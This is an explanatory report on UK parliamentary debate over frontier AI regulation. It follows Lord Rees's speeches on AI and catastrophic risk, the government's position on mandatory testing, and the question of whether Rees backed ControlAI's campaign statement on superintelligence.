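The argument over compulsory testing resumed on Saturday 5 December, when Metreweli called for independent evaluation before release to become an established requirement, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). She compared it with safety checks in aviation and pharmaceuticals, and contrasted the AI Security Institute's £80 million a year with more than £2 trillion of annual AI spending worldwide. That comparison exaggerates the mismatch because much of the £2 trillion is spent on data centres,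 but the institute is still small beside the companies it tests.

In a BBC interview the next day, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a testing law. He argued that most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and that British legislation could cut the country off from their newest models. Constantin (2026) covered the interview in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Rees had also started from the weakness of national rules, and concluded that the UK should help build enforceable international ones.

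Reynolds's objection is more persuasive against rules that slow development than against testing. Several leading developers already let the institute test their models, so a law requiring this need not burden them much. They might object more to a regulator that could refuse them permission to release a model.

The government would prefer an agreement through the G20, the group of major economies, which Britain chairs in 2027. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to call it the Manchester Compact and have it cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification. He has kept open the option of introducing protections at home before the negotiations end.

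## What did Rees say after July 2023, and did he back ControlAI's statement?

Rees next made a speech about AI on 4 June 2026, almost three years after the 2023 debate. His name was not on ControlAI's public list of supporters on 16 May 2026, but he may have signed since then.

### Speeches from 2023 to early 2026

Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes Hansard, lists six speeches by Rees between August 2023 and the start of 2026. Four were about universities and science policy, one about energy storage and one about biosecurity. The list covers only speeches, so Rees may also have asked ministers written questions.

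Rees mentioned AI in passing on 14 November 2023, in the debate on the King's Speech. He praised a report by Tony Blair and Lord Hague and quoted its call for research institutes in fields "like synthetic biology and AI". Parallel Parliament's *Science and Technology* (2024) includes the text. He did not mention the government's AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park less than two weeks earlier.

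He also did not speak in the main debates on AI. Rees was not among the 21 speakers UK Parliament listed for 22 March 2024, when peers debated Lord Holmes's private bill to create an AI authority. He did not speak in that year's debate on AI weapons either, or after the King's Speech of July 2024, when the new government promised rules for the most powerful models.

His speech on biosecurity in January 2024 did not mention AI either, but it made an argument that he later applied to AI. According to Parallel Parliament's *Biosecurity and Infectious Diseases* (2024), he said that making a nuclear weapon takes elaborate equipment that international inspectors can monitor, whereas biotechnology takes only small-scale equipment that also has legitimate uses and that thousands of laboratories already have. He wanted independent monitoring of the high-security laboratories that study lethal pathogens,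 but he doubted that worldwide rules could be enforced any better than drug or tax laws are.

He also explained why a disaster could be catastrophic without killing a large share of the population. Villages in 14th-century Europe kept functioning even when the Black Death halved their numbers. A modern society, he said, could face serious unrest as soon as its hospitals were overwhelmed, perhaps before 1 percent of people had died. He fears network failures for the same reason, expecting most of the harm to come after the first breakdown.

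Rees did not speak in either of the January 2026 debates on superintelligence. Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, came closest to his view on 8 January. She described a power cut in Berlin that had begun the previous Saturday and affected 45,000 households, four hospitals and 74 care homes, many of which had to wait until Wednesday for power (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She said that AI had nothing to do with it. She then discussed a flood prediction service that the council in Northumberland was testing for rivers that rise very quickly. AI might improve the forecasts, but only while the electricity and data connections worked, and a bad storm could cut both just when people needed a warning.

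### Insurance against catastrophe

Rees did not take part in the Lords debate on large language models on 21 November 2024, but the Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger quoted a TED talk by him (Hansard). In the 2014 talk, Rees argued that it is worth paying a substantial premium to guard against a devastating event even if it is unlikely, just as people insure their houses against fire.

Suppose a house would cost £300,000 to rebuild and has a 1 in 3,000 chance of burning down each year. The average loss is £100 a year, but a sensible owner may pay £150 for insurance because she could not afford to rebuild after a fire. In the same way, a government might spend more on preventing a catastrophe than the average loss would justify.

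Rees went further on extinction, saying that people should not accept even a one in a billion risk of it. He thought a disaster that killed everybody would be incomparably worse than one that killed 90 percent of humanity, because it would also end a future that could last billions of years. This helps to explain how he could sign a statement about extinction from AI in 2023 and call an AI takeover science fiction in the same year.

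The comparison with fire insurance has limits. An insurer pays the owner after a fire, but nobody could compensate humanity for its extinction, so the money has to go towards prevention. Insurers also have records of how often houses burn down, and there are no similar records for AI. The argument also can't settle how a government should divide its money, because it supports precautions against asteroids and engineered viruses as well, and nobody could show that those risks were below one in a billion either.

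### The speech of 4 June 2026

Lord Holmes had asked ministers what they thought of the case for a cross-sector AI bill. So many peers wanted to speak in the one-hour debate that Baroness Harding complained of "two-minute soundbites", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Rees spoke for two or three minutes.

Rees began with the benefits of smartphones and the web, and welcomed machines that could supplement or replace people in routine legal work, accountancy and even surgery. He said this "clearly needs regulation at a national level". He repeated his 2023 warning about fake news and extremist diatribes almost word for word, and added that social media can spread panic, rumour and "psychic and economic contagion" at the speed of light.

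His wording on extinction was slightly softer than before. In 2023 he had said the headlines "may be scaremongering", and now he named Geoffrey Hinton and said that talk of human extinction "may be an exaggeration". He still worried less about a takeover than about cascading failures. In 2023 he had spoken only of networks failing, but he now mentioned "breakdowns or sabotage".

That addition fits the rest of the speech, which was largely about people who mean harm. Rees argued that the "Atomic Energy Authority" works because nobody can build an atom bomb without large, conspicuous facilities, whereas cybercriminals and the makers of rogue viruses are much harder to control. He probably meant the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, since the UK Atomic Energy Authority researches nuclear fusion.

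Other peers had already disagreed about whether AI is like nuclear weapons in this respect. Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative, said on 8 January that advanced AI depends on chips made by a few specialised machines and housed in huge data centres, where governments could monitor them. Three weeks later another Conservative, Lord Markham, said that superintelligent AI would take far fewer resources than a bomb and would be much easier to hide (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

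Goldsmith's argument is stronger for today's frontier models, because companies train them on many thousands of chips in buildings that are hard to hide. But a criminal who only wants to use a model does not need to train one. Rees's comparison therefore explains why misuse is hard to police, and gives little reason not to regulate the few companies that build the models.

Rees did not mention his two main points on regulation from 2023, drug-style testing and companies that move abroad to escape rules. He may have left them out only because he had so little time. He also did not say whether he supported the kind of bill that Holmes wanted, though he called for a balance between innovation and preventing disasters that "could be catastrophic". He ended by quoting what he called a well-known proverb, that the unfamiliar is not the same as the improbable, which he had also used in the TED talk.

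Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, did not name Rees. She came closest to his concern when answering Lord Taylor about the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. She said the bill would protect services the public relies on by making organisations manage cyber, physical and operational risks, whatever technology those risks came from.

### ControlAI's campaign

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. It says it began briefing UK politicians in November 2024. Its staff contact a politician, explain the risk of extinction in a meeting, ask the politician to sign its statement, and then encourage the new supporter to speak or act in Parliament. Lord Fairfax and Lord Hunt, who secured the two debates of January 2026, both thanked the group for its support.

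ControlAI's statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, according to an Effective Altruism Forum article that lgonza co-wrote. There were 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three staff did most of the campaign's work. The article draws partly on ControlAI's own figures, and its writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. The campaign seems to have grown slowly after that, because Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, still put the number at more than 125 on 30 July.

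ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* listed about 120 names in mid-May, more than 40 of them in the Lords. At least six had spoken in the July 2023 debate: Ravensdale, Fairfax, Browne, Clement-Jones, Colville and Camrose. Camrose is the most surprising, because he had defended the White Paper as the minister that day.

### The statement and Rees's 2023 speech

The statement is only three short paragraphs long. The table compares its claims with what Rees told the Lords in July 2023.

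| ControlAI's statement | Rees in July 2023 |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies want the risk of extinction to be a global priority | Said that headlines quoting experts on extinction "may be scaremongering" |
| Specialised AI helps growth, innovation and public services | Praised AI's ability to manage traffic and electricity grids, but feared depending on networks that might fail |
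| Superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security | Called a takeover a science-fiction scenario and said it was unclear whether machines would reach superhuman intelligence |
| The UK should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems | Said "Regulation is needed", and wanted thorough testing and enforceable global rules |

Rees could probably accept the first claim, despite his remark about scaremongering, because it reports what other people have said and he signed the sentence it refers to.

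Rees would probably hesitate most over the claim about superintelligence, which says that such systems "would" compromise security, not that they might, and mentions no other danger. Someone could accept the claim and still think superintelligence is a long way off, since it only covers what would happen if somebody built it. But Rees has told the Lords twice that his main concern is something else.

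From Rees's point of view, the statement's claim about specialised AI could understate the risk from ordinary software. A program that forecasts electricity demand is specialised, and a bug in it could start the kind of failure he fears. Rules for only the most powerful systems might not cover such a program.

Rees would agree with the last claim at least in part. Labour made its promise of binding rules in 2024, so he could not have commented on it in the 2023 debate, but he already wanted rules that companies could not evade. He asked for a global system, while the statement asks the UK to act. The two are compatible, since a British law could be a first step towards a global system.

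The statement that politicians sign does not ask for a ban, but ControlAI's other proposals go well beyond it. According to Parallel Parliament, Clement-Jones told peers on 29 January that the campaign also wanted licences for advanced AI and proof of safety before deployment. That is quite close to the drug-style testing Rees had called for. In March 2026 MPs tabled an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order AI systems or data centres to be shut down in an emergency. Its definition of an emergency included large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure, which is close to Rees's main fear.

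### What his absence from the list means

The list shows only that Rees had not publicly joined the campaign by mid-May. Most peers had not, and many have probably never met with ControlAI. About half of the politicians who did meet with it and were not already supporters chose not to sign.

Several peers who want more regulation than Rees has asked for were also missing. Strasburger told the House on 29 January that a moratorium and binding international rules were "our only hope", but his name was not there. Holmes had written his own AI bill, and Lord Tarassenko had wanted to bring in a bill to make the AI Security Institute independent, but their names were missing too.

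The list may also have been incomplete, because it had slightly fewer names than the 125 signatories reported 11 days earlier. ControlAI asks politicians whether it can show their names and faces on its website, so a few may have signed without being listed there.

Rees's speech in June does not show whether he backed the statement. Unlike Lord Watson, he did not declare that he had joined the campaign, but four supporters who spoke that afternoon, including Lord McNally and the Bishop of Hereford, did not mention the campaign either.

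### Other public statements

The only AI statement Rees is known to have signed is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023. By signing it, he agreed that extinction risk from AI should be a priority, but did not endorse a law, a ban or a pause in development. Goldsmith read the statement to peers in January 2026 and named Hinton and Sam Altman of OpenAI among the signatories, but not Rees.

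More recent appeals go further. On 29 January, Baroness Foster told the House about a statement in which some 800 prominent people call for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific and public agreement about it. Clement-Jones said he had joined the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories ask governments to agree on international limits for the most dangerous uses and behaviour of AI. Neither peer mentioned Rees as a signatory, but hundreds of people signed each appeal, so the omission proves little.

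The appeal for red lines with proper enforcement would fit Rees's 2023 request for a regulatory system "with global range", but supporting the appeal for a prohibition on superintelligence would commit him to more than he has asked for in the Lords.
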